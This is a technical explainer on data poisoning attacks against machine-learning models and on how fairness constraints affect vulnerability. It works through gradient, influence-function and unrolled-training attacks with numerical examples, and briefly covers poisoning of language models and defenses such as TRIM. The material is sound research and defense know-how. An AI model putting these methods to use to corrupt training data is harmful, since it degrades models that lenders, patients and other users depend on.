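# Data poisoning attacks on unconstrained models, and whether fairness constraints change a model's vulnerability

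## Poisoned training data and fairness constraints: the basic definitions

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model makes mistakes once people use it. Such attacks are possible because developers scrape training data or take it from users, and seldom check every record. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations with its users and picked up offensive statements from them.

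Research on algorithmic fairness studies models that treat groups of people unequally. A common remedy is a fairness constraint, which requires some statistic, such as the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan, to be equal or nearly equal across groups. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) argued in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* that such constraints make a model easier to poison. But a fairness constraint can also undo the damage from some kinds of biased data. Most experiments on how these constraints affect a model's vulnerability date from 2020 to 2023 and use small classifiers trained on tables of personal records.

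### A classifier and its training

Suppose a lender must decide which applicants get a loan. For each past borrower, the lender has a list of features $x$ (income, payment history, size of the loan) and a label $y$, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if they defaulted. A binary classifier $f_\theta$ maps the features to one of the two labels. Its parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. In logistic regression, the kind of model Chang and colleagues attacked, these are one weight per feature and a constant.

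Training needs a measure of error on a single example, the loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$. Logistic regression uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. If the model puts a borrower's chance of repaying at 90 percent, the loss is about 0.11 when the borrower repays and 2.3 when the borrower defaults. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set $D$:

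$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{|D|}\, L(\theta; D), \qquad L(\theta; D) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

An unconstrained model is trained by this minimization with no further condition. The formula weights planted and genuine records equally. Because one confidently wrong prediction adds about as much loss as twenty confidently right ones, a modest number of well-chosen records can shift the parameters substantially.

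### The attacker's problem

Suppose the lender has a clean data set $D_c$ of $n$ records, and an attacker contributes a set $D_p$ of $\varepsilon n$ more. The poisoning ratio $\varepsilon$ compares poison with clean data, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ one record in eleven is poison. (Theorists usually count the corruption rate $\alpha$ instead, the adversary's share of the whole training set, and often assume malicious noise, in which the adversary replaces a random fraction $\alpha$ of the examples with anything at all.) The attacker wants the trained model to do badly on future applicants:

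$$\max_{D_p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat\theta; X, Y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)}{|D_c \cup D_p|}$$

The attacker chooses the poison so that, after the lender has trained as well as possible on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, the expected loss on clean data is as high as possible. This is a bilevel problem, an optimization with another optimization inside it. The attacker cannot compute the expected loss over all future applicants, so they use the average loss on a sample, either a separate validation set or the clean training data.

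The problem is hard for two reasons. First, the attacker's objective depends on the poison only through the outcome of training, and that dependence is non-convex even when the lender's own loss is convex. An attacker who improves the poison step by step can therefore stop at a set that is better than similar sets but not the best overall. Second, the attacker must retrain the model on each candidate set to learn its effect, and there are more than $10^{280}$ ways to choose 200 records from 2,000 candidates. Restricting the attacker to changing labels does not help much, because finding the best labels to flip is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note. Practical attacks differ mainly in how they avoid the retraining.

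### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker can do

An indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on test data as a whole. A targeted attack aims to cause wrong predictions for particular examples, such as one applicant, while leaving the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. This makes it harder to notice, as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out. A subgroup attack aims to cause wrong predictions for everyone who fits some description, such as the applicants from one district. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as an odd value in one field, and later adds the trigger to any application that they want to receive their chosen answer. Research on poisoning now extends to large language models, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), but it still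 divides attacks broadly into indiscriminate and targeted. What follows mainly covers indiscriminate attacks, because nearly all the comparisons between fair and unconstrained models use them.

Attackers also differ in what they can do to the training data. Chang and colleagues consider two fairly weak attackers, both of whom draw on a pool of real records. In adversarial sampling, the attacker can only choose which real, correctly labeled records enter the training set. In adversarial labeling, the attacker can also flip the labels of the chosen records. The reasoning is that someone inside a lending business would find it hard to fabricate loan applications, but could leave some files out and put others in, or influence the decisions that later serve as labels. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, add the ability to change the features of chosen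 records. Attacks that create both the features and labels of poisoned records from scratch assume an even more powerful attacker.

An attacker's success depends on knowledge as much as on access. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the type of model and the training settings. A black-box attacker typically collects similar data, trains a substitute model, designs the poison against it and hopes the poison also works on the real model. Chang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who also knows the fairness constraint. Few real attackers know this much, so the study's results are closer to a worst case for an attacker with a given level of access than to a forecast.

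### Three definitions of fairness

Let $S$ be a protected attribute, such as race or sex, that divides a lender's applicants into groups A and B. Demographic parity holds when both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, here approvals. Equal opportunity holds when both groups have the same true positive rate, meaning the lender approves the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay. Equalized odds requires equal opportunity and also equal false positive rates, meaning the lender approves the same share of the applicants in each group who would default. A hypothetical example with 150 applicants shows how far the three criteria can diverge.

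| Group | Would repay | Approved among them | Would default | Approved among them | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 people) | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 8 (20%) | 56 (56%) |
| B (50 people) | 25 | 18 (72%) | 25 | 10 (40%) | 28 (56%) |

The approval rates are identical, so demographic parity holds exactly. Equal opportunity fails by 8 percentage points (80 against 72). Equalized odds fails by 20 points, the larger of the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds because of cases like this one, where a lender selects carefully in one group and carelessly in the other but still satisfies demographic parity. They also objected that a perfect classifier can violate demographic parity. Here, it would approve 60 percent of group A and 50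 percent of group B.

The fairness gap $\Delta$ is the largest difference between groups in whatever the constraint equalizes. For equalized odds, Chang and colleagues write it in terms of error rates, which gives the same differences:

$$\Delta(\theta, D) = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Big|\Pr_D[f_\theta(X) \neq y \mid S{=}A, Y{=}y] - \Pr_D[f_\theta(X) \neq y \mid S{=}B, Y{=}y]\Big|$$

The fairness tolerance $\delta$ is the largest gap that the lender allows, so the constraint is $\Delta(\theta, D) \le \delta$, and $\delta = 0$ means exact fairness. The lender can check the gap only on the training data $D$, and a model that meets the tolerance there may exceed it on new applicants, even without tampering.

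### Two ways to enforce the constraint

The main experiments use two methods. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, build the constraint into training by turning it into a game:

$$\min_{Q}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathrm{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(v_k(Q) - c_k\big)$$

Here $Q$ is a random mixture of classifiers, $\mathrm{err}(Q)$ its training error, $v_k(Q)$ the amount by which a group's rate departs from the average in one direction, and $c_k$ the departure allowed. One player chooses classifiers, and the other sets the penalties $\lambda_k$, raising them where the current mixture violates the constraint. In each round, the penalties determine a loss for approving each training record, and an ordinary learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples finds the classifier with the lowest total loss. The rounds continue until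 neither player could gain much by changing its choice. The result is a randomized classifier, which picks one of the accumulated classifiers at random for each decision and does not need the applicant's group as an input.

The penalties give a record more influence the smaller its subgroup is. Under equalized odds with two groups, the penalty adjustments for people with the same label must sum to zero across the groups. In the table, 25 people in group B and 60 in group A would repay, so the adjustment for each of the 25 is 2.4 times as large as for each of the 60 and has the opposite sign.

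Because the method compares each group with the average rather than with the other group, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound $\delta$ that the user sets. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a proposal for information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, reports this for one toolkit's version. Setting $\delta$ to 0.01 may therefore permit a gap of 0.02.

The method of Hardt and colleagues is called post-processing because it corrects a classifier's decisions after training. The lender trains an unconstrained classifier, then randomly reverses some of its decisions, at rates that depend on the applicant's group and the classifier's decision. Two groups and two decisions give four rates, and a linear program finds the ones that equalize the odds at the lowest expected loss.

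The lender in the table loses the least accuracy by leaving group B's predictions as they are and making group A's worse. It keeps each approval in group A with probability 0.83 and changes each rejection to an approval with probability 0.29. Group A then has a true positive rate of 72 percent and a false positive rate of 40 percent, the same as group B. Overall accuracy falls from 75 to 67 percent, without any benefit to group B. Under equalized odds, a post-processed classifier can't predict any group better than the group it predicts worst, so an attacker who makes predictions worse for a small group can make them worse for everyone.

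How much profit a lender loses to the correction depends on the fairness definition. Using a sample of about 300,000 US credit scores from 2003, Hardt and colleagues calculated that a lender would keep 92.8 percent of the maximum profit under equal opportunity, 80.2 percent under equalized odds and 69.8 percent under demographic parity. They also proved that post-processing a nearly optimal score yields a nearly optimal fair classifier. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) showed, however, that post-processing can be highly suboptimal. The two results are compatible because the guarantee depends on the quality of the starting score, which poisoning targets. Post-processing also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when making the decision, which the law or the data may not allow.

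### The attacker's problem against a fair model

With a fairness constraint, the attacker's goal stays the same and the lender's part of the problem changes:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat\theta; X, Y)\big] \quad \text{where} \quad \hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{L(\theta; D_c \cup D_p)}{|D_c \cup D_p|} \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; \Delta(\theta, D_c \cup D_p) \le \delta$$

This is an idealization for post-processing, where the lender minimizes the loss first and meets the constraint in a separate step. The poisoned data now affects both the loss and the constraint, and the attacker can exploit either. Suppose the attacker adds five people from group B who repaid but whom the classifier rejects. The classifier's accuracy on the enlarged set drops by only about 2 points, but group B's true positive rate drops from 18 in 25 to 18 in 30, which widens the equal opportunity gap from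 8 points to 20. A lender committed to a small gap must change the model to narrow it, although nothing about the real applicants has changed.

The constraint also makes the attack harder to compute. For an unconstrained model with a convex loss, the attacker can replace the inner minimization with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero. The fairness gap is not convex. It is also not a sum over records, so the contribution of any one poisoned record depends on all the others. Van and colleagues also broaden the attacker's goal to maximizing a weighted sum of prediction loss and unfairness, with weights the attacker can adjust.

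### What "more vulnerable" can mean

A claim that fair models are more vulnerable may refer to their accuracy under attack, the drop from their accuracy on clean data, or how unfair they become on new data. These measures can rank models differently. Chang and colleagues trained two fair models on COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants, and poisoned both with the same adversarial sampling attack at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The post-processed model, with $\delta = 0$, fell from 87.4 percent accuracy to 71.6. The model from the reductions approach, with $\delta = 0.01$, fell further, from 93.5 to 73.1, but was still more accurate under attack.

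The post-processed model's final accuracy was 1.5 points lower than the reductions model's, a small difference relative to the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.4 and 3.0 points). But the attack reduced its accuracy by less, 15.8 points compared with 20.4. It had started from a lower accuracy because enforcing exact fairness had already reduced it by about 6 points. The post-processed model was also less fair after the attack, with a fairness gap on test data that reached 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the reductions model.

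## Attacks that differentiate the fully trained model

When the training loss is smooth, an attacker can use calculus to find the most harmful way to edit a poisoned record, without retraining the model on every candidate edit. From a single trained model, they calculate how the parameters would shift if the record changed slightly, and therefore which direction of change would raise the error on clean data fastest. They then use gradient ascent, moving the record a short way in that direction, retraining the model, and repeating both steps until the error stops rising.

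### The implicit gradient

Take a poisoned record $(x_p, y_p)$ whose label stays fixed while its features $x_p$ vary. Let $A(\theta)$ be the attacker's objective, for instance the loss on a set of clean records. For most models no formula expresses the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ in terms of $x_p$. But the attacker does know that training ended at a minimum, where the gradient of the training loss is zero:

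$$\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta; D_c \cup D_p) = 0$$

The same must hold after the record has moved and the lender has retrained. A small movement $dx_p$ changes the gradient directly, because the record's own loss depends on its features. The resulting shift in the parameters, $d\hat\theta$, changes the gradient too. For the gradient to stay at zero, the changes must cancel:

$$H\,d\hat\theta + M\,dx_p = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta}{dx_p} = -H^{-1}M$$

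Here $H = \nabla^2_\theta L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and $M = \nabla_x \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\hat\theta; x_p, y_p)$ is the mixed second derivative of the poisoned record's loss. This is implicit differentiation: it gives the derivative of $\hat\theta$ without a formula for $\hat\theta$ itself. The chain rule then gives the direction in which to move the record:

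$$\nabla_{x_p} A = -M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta A(\hat\theta)$$

$M$ measures how strongly moving the record pulls on each parameter, and the inverse Hessian measures how far the parameters move in response. If the training loss curves steeply in some direction, the other records keep the parameters from moving far that way, so the poison has little effect there. After each step, if the record has left the allowed region, the attacker moves it back, for example by lowering an income to the highest value the lender's form accepts.

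### A worked example

Suppose a model fits the line $y = \theta x$ by least squares to two clean points, (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the attacker adds a third point, $(x, -1)$. Without the poison, $\theta$ is 1 and the line fits perfectly. With half the squared error as the loss, the training gradient on all three points is

$$5(\theta - 1) + x(\theta x + 1)$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives $\theta = (5 - x)/(5 + x^2)$, which is 0.667 at $x = 1$. The Hessian is the derivative of the gradient with respect to $\theta$, which is $5 + x^2 = 6$ here. The mixed derivative is the derivative of the gradient with respect to $x$, which is $2\theta x + 1 = 2.333$. So $d\theta/dx = -2.333/6 = -0.389$. This model is simple enough to have a formula for $\theta$, and differentiating that formula gives the same number.

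The loss on the clean points is $2.5(\theta - 1)^2$, or 0.278 at $\theta = 0.667$. Its slope with respect to $\theta$ is $5(\theta - 1) = -1.667$, so its slope with respect to $x$ is $-1.667 \times -0.389 = 0.648$. An ascent step of size 0.5 moves the poison by 0.324. After retraining, the clean loss has nearly doubled.

| Position of the poison ($x$) | Trained $\theta$ | Loss on the clean points |
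|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 0.667 | 0.278 |
| 1.324 (after one step) | 0.544 | 0.519 |
| 2 (edge of the clean data) | 0.333 | 1.111 |
| 10.5 (best position anywhere) | −0.048 | 2.744 |

An attacker who can put the point anywhere does about two and a half times as much damage as one who must stay within the range of the clean data, so damage estimates for this kind of attack depend heavily on where the point is allowed to go. Beyond 10.5 the damage shrinks, because a line through the origin needs only a slightly negative slope to pass close to a very distant point at height −1.

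The result also depends on where the poison starts. If it starts between −1 and 0, gradient ascent takes it to a local maximum at $x = -0.48$, where the clean loss is only 0.006. If it starts to the left of −1, it keeps moving left indefinitely, and the loss approaches 2.5.

### Support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, applied this method to the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. An SVM's boundary depends only on the training examples that lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary.

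The derivative is awkward to compute because the SVM's optimality conditions are equations only for the examples exactly on the edge of the margin. Biggio and colleagues differentiated those equations, which gives a formula that holds as long as no example crosses the edge. They therefore moved the poison in tiny steps of fixed size and updated the trained SVM after each step, starting from the existing solution. If the poison drifts outside the margin on the side that matches its label, it stops affecting the boundary and the attack stalls.

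They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with SVMs that distinguished 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each training set had 100 images, and the attacker chose the poison using 500 validation images. The attack started with a real image under the wrong label and adjusted its pixels. In the runs they show, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent, far more than the wrong label alone did. The adjustments also made the images look more like the digits they were labeled as. For example, the lower part of a 7 labeled as a 1 became straighter.

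A single record has an unusually large effect in this setting because each image has 784 pixels and the SVM learned from only 100 images. When Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned images, the error averaged over many random training sets rose steadily, but results varied widely between runs. They also acknowledged that an attacker may not control the labels. For example, someone who sends a message to a spam filter's users cannot control whether they mark it as spam.

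### A general recipe

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) showed that the same approach works for any learner with a suitably regular convex objective, if the attacker can change the data continuously. The paper replaced the training problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) optimality conditions, which extend the zero-gradient condition to learners with constraints on their parameters. The implicit function theorem then gives the derivative, provided that the matrix to be inverted has full rank.

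Their attacker alters existing records to produce a particular model, so the objective adds the trained model's distance from that target to the effort of changing the data. In one experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on 4,601 emails, to ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word's counts from every email would have taken an effort of 390, measured by the size of the changes. The gradient attack took 232, by lowering the counts in spam and raising them in legitimate email until the word no longer distinguished the two.

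The attack can depend heavily on how the attacker measures effort. Mei and Zhu fitted a line to the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen between 1900 and 2000. The line fell by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted to make it flat. An attacker who minimizes the sum of squared changes tilts the whole series slightly. With a slope of exactly 0.1, the attacker removes 5 days from the first year, adds 5 to the last, and changes the years between by less. An attacker who minimizes the sum of absolute changes adds about 170 days to the last year and changes nothing else. Both attacks flatten the line, but the second would be obvious on a chart.

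### Feature selection and regression

Regularization, a penalty on large weights, helps a model avoid fitting random noise. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues asked whether it also protects against poisoned training data in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (2015). They attacked three linear models that differ in their penalty. LASSO penalizes the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero and so selects features. Ridge regression penalizes the squares of the weights and spreads weight over many features. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

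The models learned to detect malicious PDF files from the counts of 114 keywords in 300 training files. When the attacker added 75 poisoned files ($\varepsilon = 0.25$), LASSO's error rate rose from 2 to about 20 percent. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Randomly chosen files with flipped labels did much less damage. When less than 5 percent of the training set was poisoned, the features LASSO selected overlapped with its original selection little more than randomly chosen features would have. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression resisted better because it gives no single feature much weight. An attacker with similar data did about as well as one with the actual training set.

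Xiao and colleagues also restricted the allowed region, capping each keyword count at 20, because an attacker who can repeat a keyword without limit can influence training arbitrarily. Keyword counts must be whole numbers, so following the gradient exactly may produce an impossible file. For such cases, they proposed using the gradient to pick the few most promising features, trying a change to each one separately, and keeping the best change.

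Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, extended the attack to regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. The response $y_p$ is then continuous, so the attacker can use the gradient to change the features and the response together. They compared several versions of the attack, and the results below are for LASSO on house prices with 20 percent of the training set poisoned. The attacks started from copies of real houses, with responses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker either inverted each response (0.3 becomes 0.7) or inverted and rounded it (0.3 becomes 1).

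| Starting response | What the attack adjusts | Loss it tries to raise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted | Features | Clean training data | 0.054 |
| Inverted and rounded | Features | Clean training data | 0.172 |
| Inverted | Features and response | Clean training data | 0.052 |
| Inverted | Features and response | Validation data | 0.369 |

Adjusting the response made no difference in this case until the attacker also switched to validation data, although Jagielski and colleagues emphasize its benefit. That switch multiplied the error by seven, probably because the encoded data had 275 features and fewer than 500 training records, so the model could still fit its clean training data fairly well while failing on new houses. Rounding the starting responses, with no other change, tripled the error, which shows how much gradient ascent depends on its starting point.

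Their most serious example was a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With 20 percent poison, the median change in LASSO's recommended dose was 139 percent, and for a tenth of the patients the change was at least 359 percent. With 8 percent poison, the median change was still about 75 percent.

These figures apply when the developer trains on every record. Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defense called TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the records with the smallest errors and leaves out the rest. Poison far from the regression line has large errors, which make it both effective and easy to find. TRIM generally kept the model's error within 1 percent of the unpoisoned model's.

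Jagielski and colleagues also built a much simpler attack that doesn't use gradients. It draws random records resembling the training data, pushes their features to the extremes, and gives each record whichever extreme response the model fits worse. On the house data, it took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the gradient attack. It usually did less damage, but on the loan data it beat the best gradient attack on LASSO by 11 percent.

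### Influence functions

Statisticians have long asked how a fitted model would change if one observation counted slightly more. The answer is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted to modern machine learning. If a record $z$ receives a small extra weight $w$ in the average training loss, the parameters respond at the rate

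$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw}\bigg|_{w=0} = -\bar{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\hat\theta; z)$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the Hessian of the average loss. The derivation is the one above, with the record's weight in place of its features. For continuous features, Koh and Liang note, an attack based on influence is mathematically equivalent to the gradient attack of Biggio and colleagues. Influence can also estimate the effect of a change that has no gradient, such as flipping a label. The attacker adds the influence of the flipped record and subtracts that of the original. Koh and Liang did not test attacks of this discrete kind.

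The estimate is a straight-line extrapolation, so it works best for small changes. In the least-squares example, the predicted drop in $\theta$ from adding the poison at $x = 1$ is 0.4, and the true drop is 0.33. At $x = 2$ the predicted drop is 1.2 and the true drop is 0.67, and at $x = 10.5$ they are 24 and 1.05. The error comes from leaving out the curvature that the poison adds to the training loss, and extreme points add the most. An attacker who ranked candidates by influence alone would overrate those points, which is a good reason to retrain after each step.

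Koh and Liang used influence in a targeted attack, which changes predictions for chosen images. They took Inception, a deep network already trained to recognize images, and retrained only its last layer on 1,800 images to distinguish dogs from fish. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For 57 percent of those 591, an invisible change to one training image was enough to make the prediction wrong. Altering two images was enough for 77 percent, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

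This result is striking, but it is limited evidence about deep networks because all layers except the last were frozen. Training the last layer amounts to logistic regression on features that the network computes, which is a convex problem. The attack had to differentiate through the whole network to find the right pixels, but it only had to predict how the last layer would learn.

### The cost of the Hessian

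Computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations for $n$ records and $p$ parameters. A lender with 2,000 records and 100 features needs about 21 million operations, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The Hessian alone has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters.

Koh and Liang avoided building the matrix. The attacker needs only the vector $v = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta A$, and multiplying the Hessian by any vector takes about as much computation as a gradient. The conjugate gradient method uses such products to approach $v$ iteratively, with computation proportional to $np$ per round. A version that needs less computation samples one record per round instead of using them all. The attacker can then reuse $v$ for every poisoned record, because only $M$ differs between them.

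Retraining adds further computation. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) points out that attacks based on the implicit function theorem must train the model until the optimality conditions hold before computing each gradient. The paper instead differentiates through the steps of training.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation needs an invertible Hessian. If two features always have the same value, ordinary least squares can shift weight between them without changing any prediction, so the minimum is not unique and the inverse does not exist. A ridge penalty makes the Hessian invertible by adding curvature in every direction. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) relies on such a penalty to guarantee that each poisoned data set leads to exactly one model.

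The loss must also be smooth. When Koh and Liang computed influence for an SVM directly, they greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples, because the second derivative of its loss does not indicate how close an example is to the edge of the margin. After they replaced the sharp corner in the loss with a slight curve, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.95. A fairness constraint poses a harder version of this problem. The fairness gap counts approvals and rejections, so it stays constant under most small changes in the parameters and jumps when a decision flips. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the attacker has no gradient to follow.

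Developers often stop training before a model converges. Koh and Liang tested this case with a small image network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 steps. They added an artificial penalty to make the Hessian invertible, and the predicted effects of removing training images still had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured effects.

The attacker also treats the training settings as fixed, although a developer may tune them on the poisoned data. Costa and colleagues describe experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2021) in which the developer chose a stronger penalty as the amount of poison increased. The stronger penalty limited the attacker's influence but also pushed the model's weights toward zero.

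Even when every assumption holds, gradient ascent can stop short of the best attack, and attempts to find that attack have had limited success. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) reports that a commercial solver could find the optimum only for toy problems with one poisoned record and at most two features of each type. Costa and colleagues rewrote the attack on logistic regression so that its only non-convex parts are products of two bounded variables. Their version gave much tighter upper limits on the possible damage within an hour, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult. The published figures are therefore lower bounds on the damage an attacker with the same powers could do.

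Local attacks are nonetheless fast and often effective. Costa and colleagues ran their attack from five random starts on eight data sets, with labels fixed in advance and split evenly between the classes. On seven of the data sets, the attack took less than a second on average. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on a spam data set, 13 on forged banknotes and 1.4 on breast cancer diagnoses. The largest drop at any ratio was 29 points, on the banknotes. They do not claim to know which properties of a data set explain why the drop varies.

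Their spam results also show that loss can rise without a similar drop in accuracy. Most of the damage to accuracy had already occurred at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 increased the attacker's objective, the total loss on the clean training data, from about 908 to 998. Additional poison can make a model more confident in its mistakes without causing many new ones.

### Deep networks

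In a deep network, the training loss has many minima, and a small change in the data can send training toward a different one. The implicit gradient describes only how the current minimum moves. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they were highly imprecise. Their accuracy also depended on the network's design, the strength of the penalty on its weights and the choice of test images.

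Some of the apparent error may come from how researchers check the estimates. They usually remove a record, retrain the network and compare the results, but the network's parameters can change during further training even if the data stay the same. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reexamined the earlier experiments and validation procedures in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

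*Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that influence estimates now require little enough computation to use at scale. More recent work has also changed how people use them. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), for example, uses them to defend models that summarize text. It scores each training example by its average influence on 1,000 clean documents, then passes the 20 percent with the largest scores to a second filter that examines their meaning. The first filter is coarse, so it can tolerate considerable error in individual scores.

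Other researchers no longer rely on the final model alone. *f-INE* (2025) estimates influence while allowing for randomness in training. Its poisoning experiment used gradients from 100 points spread across a language model's training, and the scores were less useful with only 60 or 80. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to look earlier in training. A local approximation of the poison's effect is valid only late in training, when each update is small. By then the poison has already shifted the parameters around which the approximation is made, so a derivative taken there cannot capture the whole effect.

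## Attacks that differentiate or imitate the training run

The implicit gradient assumes that training ended exactly at a minimum, which is rarely true of neural networks. An attacker can instead differentiate through the $T$ training steps that produced the model. This requires neither a minimum nor an inverse Hessian, but the attacker must know or guess how the developer trains. Some later attacks differentiate through only one or two steps, and in another the attacker chooses poison that makes training imitate a run the attacker has recorded.

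### Differentiating through gradient descent

Suppose the lender trains by gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, starting from $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t; D_c \cup D_p)$$

Let $J_t = d\theta_t/dx_p$ be the effect of the poisoned record's features on the parameters after $t$ steps. The starting parameters do not depend on the poison, so $J_0 = 0$. Differentiating both sides of the update gives

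$$J_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,J_t - \eta M_t$$

where $H_t$ and $M_t$ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative from the previous section, evaluated at $\theta_t$. The first term carries forward the effect that the poison has already had, and the second adds its pull on the current step. If training converges, $J$ stops changing. Setting $J = (I - \eta H)J - \eta M$ and solving gives $-H^{-1}M$, the implicit gradient. For a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, trained to convergence, the two methods therefore agree.

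In the least-squares example with the poison at $x = 1$, the training gradient is $6\theta - 4$, the Hessian is 6 and the mixed derivative is $2\theta + 1$. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1. The first step changes $\theta$ to 0.4 and its derivative with respect to $x$ to −0.1. The second step changes $\theta$ to 0.56 and the derivative to $0.4 \times (-0.1) - 0.1 \times 1.8 = -0.22$.

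| Training steps | $\theta$ | $d\theta/dx$ | Slope of the clean loss with respect to $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.22 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 0.624 | −0.3 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 0.660 | −0.368 | 0.626 |
| Converged | 0.667 | −0.389 | 0.648 |

The derivative after three steps is exact if the lender stops training there, but 23 percent too small if the lender trains to convergence, because the poison has not had its full effect by the third step.

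With one parameter, this bias affects only the size of the derivative, and a larger ascent step corrects for it. With many parameters, the direction can be wrong too. If the attacker starts from the trained model and unrolls $K$ further steps, the derivative along a direction with curvature $h$ reaches a fraction $1 - (1 - \eta h)^K$ of its final value. After two steps, this fraction is 84 percent when $\eta h = 0.6$, as here, but only 2 percent when $\eta h = 0.01$. A short unrolling therefore captures little of the derivative along flat directions, where the other records constrain the parameters least.

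The recursion also requires every update to be smooth, so unrolling does not help with fairness penalties that depend on counts of approvals and rejections.

### Running the steps in reverse

Carrying $J_t$ forward means storing one number for every pair of a parameter and a feature. The attacker can avoid this by working backward from the final model, as in the backpropagation that trains neural networks. They start with the vector $v_T = \nabla_\theta A(\theta_T)$, the slope of the attacker's objective, and a running total $g = 0$. Then, for $t = T-1, \dots, 0$, they compute

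$$g \leftarrow g - \eta M_t^\top v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,v_{t+1}$$

At the end, $g$ is the gradient with respect to the poison. In the three-step example, the last training step contributes 0.399, the second 0.135 and the first 0.030. These add up to the 0.564 in the table.

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. For a model with a million parameters and 10,000 steps, storing them takes about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) avoids this storage by stopping training after $T$ steps and then recomputing the earlier parameters during the backward pass. It undoes the updates one at a time, so only the current parameters are held in memory.

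Undoing an update is difficult because the learner computed it from the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the attacker no longer has. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters instead. In the example, this takes $\theta$ from 0.624 back to 0.598, although the true previous value was 0.56. The error is small near the end of training, when successive parameters are almost equal. With exact arithmetic, the attacker could solve for the previous value, but in this example doing so would multiply any rounding error by 2.5 at every step, or by nearly $10^{24}$ over 60 steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues list gradient descent with a fixed step size among the procedures that an attacker can reverse. But in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) class even simple gradient descent without momentum as irreversible, and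 warn of precision problems in reversible methods too.

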